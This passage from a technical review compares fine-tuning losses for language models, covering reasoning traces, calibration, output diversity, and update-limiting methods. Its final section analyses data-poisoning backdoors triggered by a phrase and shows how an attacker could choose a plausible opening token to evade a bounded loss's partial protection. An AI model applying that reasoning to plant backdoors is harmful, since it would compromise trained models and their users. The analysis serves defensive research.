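Yu and colleagues attribute this to improbable tokens, which are rare and mostly unimportant in short solutions but in long traces include the points where the reasoning changes direction or stops. A model that does not learn these tokens cannot reproduce the method. Answer lengths only partly support this explanation. After training on complex traces, Qwen2.5-7B wrote an average of 29,000 tokens with −p, compared with 14,000 with the log-loss, and Llama also wrote much more with −p. These two models apparently failed to learn when to stop. But both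 Qwen3 models wrote less with −p than with the log-loss, so their lower accuracy must have another cause. Perhaps they never fully adopted the long style.

The three kinds of trace differ in more than difficulty. The simple ones come from a different source, and Yu and colleagues trained on them for one pass instead of three. They also used the same learning rate for both losses. Still, the reversal occurs in all four models, and since all of the data are mathematical, it shows that the subject alone is a poor guide to the choice of loss.

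The study provides another test of the idea that −p works by ignoring errors. Yu and colleagues trained four models on medium traces that ended in a wrong answer. If −p filtered out the mistakes, its advantage should have been much larger on these traces. It averaged 1.8 points on wrong traces and 1.6 on correct ones, and the wrong answers did little harm under either loss. The errors came from a competent model and were probably plausible, such as starting a product at 2 instead of 1. A loss that discounts improbable tokens is unlikely to filter out such errors.

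### Calibration and diversity

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that fine-tuning with the log-loss tends to produce calibrated models. The theory predicts that −p makes models overconfident, but the evidence is indirect, because none of the studies of −p discussed here reports a calibration error for it. Wu and colleagues found that −p moved the probabilities of some tokens in the training text towards very high values and others towards very low ones, while the log-loss raised probabilities overall, especially low ones. Contrary to a theorem given by Wang and colleagues, the true probabilities do not in general minimize the expected t-log-loss for any positive α.

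A model trained with the log-loss is also an imperfect standard. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes the model's output less varied and raises its log-loss on ordinary text. Lowering the sampling temperature has the same effects.

For diversity, the closest measurement comes from Yu and colleagues. They sampled 16 answers to each problem and counted both the share of correct answers and the share of problems with at least one correct answer. A model that varies its approach can do well on the second count even if many attempts fail. These are the results after training on correct medium traces:

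| Model | Correct answers, −log p | Correct answers, −p | Problems solved at least once, −log p | Problems solved at least once, −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.5 | 30.7 | 57.5 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.8 | 44.1 | 69.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2 | 39.6 | 68.1 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.2 | 29.6 | 60.7 | 61.7 |

Every model gave more correct answers with −p, but for three of the four, the share of problems with at least one correct answer fell, in two cases by about seven points. One would expect this if −p mainly makes a model more certain. The drop is a disadvantage for anyone who generates many answers and picks the best, or who plans to continue with reinforcement learning, which needs occasional successes to reward.

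Some researchers want to keep a model's output varied. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes losses with this aim, including game-theoretic entropy maximization (GEM). GEM also replaces the log-loss, because the log-loss pulls the model towards the training tokens without limit. Replacing the log-loss therefore does not have to reduce diversity, although the loss −p appears to do so.

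### Limiting the update instead of the loss

Large updates can also damage abilities unrelated to the new task. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, report that ordinary fine-tuning on two specialised tasks reduced performance on other tasks by more than 53 percent. To reduce this damage, they first fine-tune a copy of the model with the log-loss, then train the original in steps, each time towards a mixture of its current predictions and the copy's. If the copy's predictions make up a tenth of the mixture, the mixture's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the current model is at most a tenth of the copy's.

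This kept the loss of other abilities below 5 percent, with nearly the full gain on the new tasks. Unlike −p, the method does not discard improbable tokens, so it can still teach new facts, but it does not remove errors either. If every step reached its target exactly and training continued long enough, the result would be the log-loss copy, so the benefit must depend on stopping early or on the steps being inexact.

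### Poisoned training data

An attacker may plant examples in the training data to make a model behave badly, for instance whenever a certain phrase appears in the question. None of the studies discussed here tests −p or another bounded loss against such poisoning. The closest evidence is the experiment with wrong labels on OpenBookQA, but those errors were random, and random errors are easier to resist than errors chosen by an attacker.

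The gradient weights suggest that the protection would be partial. Suppose a planted answer begins with a token to which the model gives probability 0.001, and each later token has probability 0.9 given the earlier ones. The first token has a gradient weight of 1.00 under the log-loss and 0.001 under −p, so a model trained with −p would be slow to learn to begin the answer. But each later token has a weight of 0.10 under the log-loss and 0.09 under −p, only slightly less. An attacker who finds a plausible way to begin the answer would therefore avoid most of the protection.
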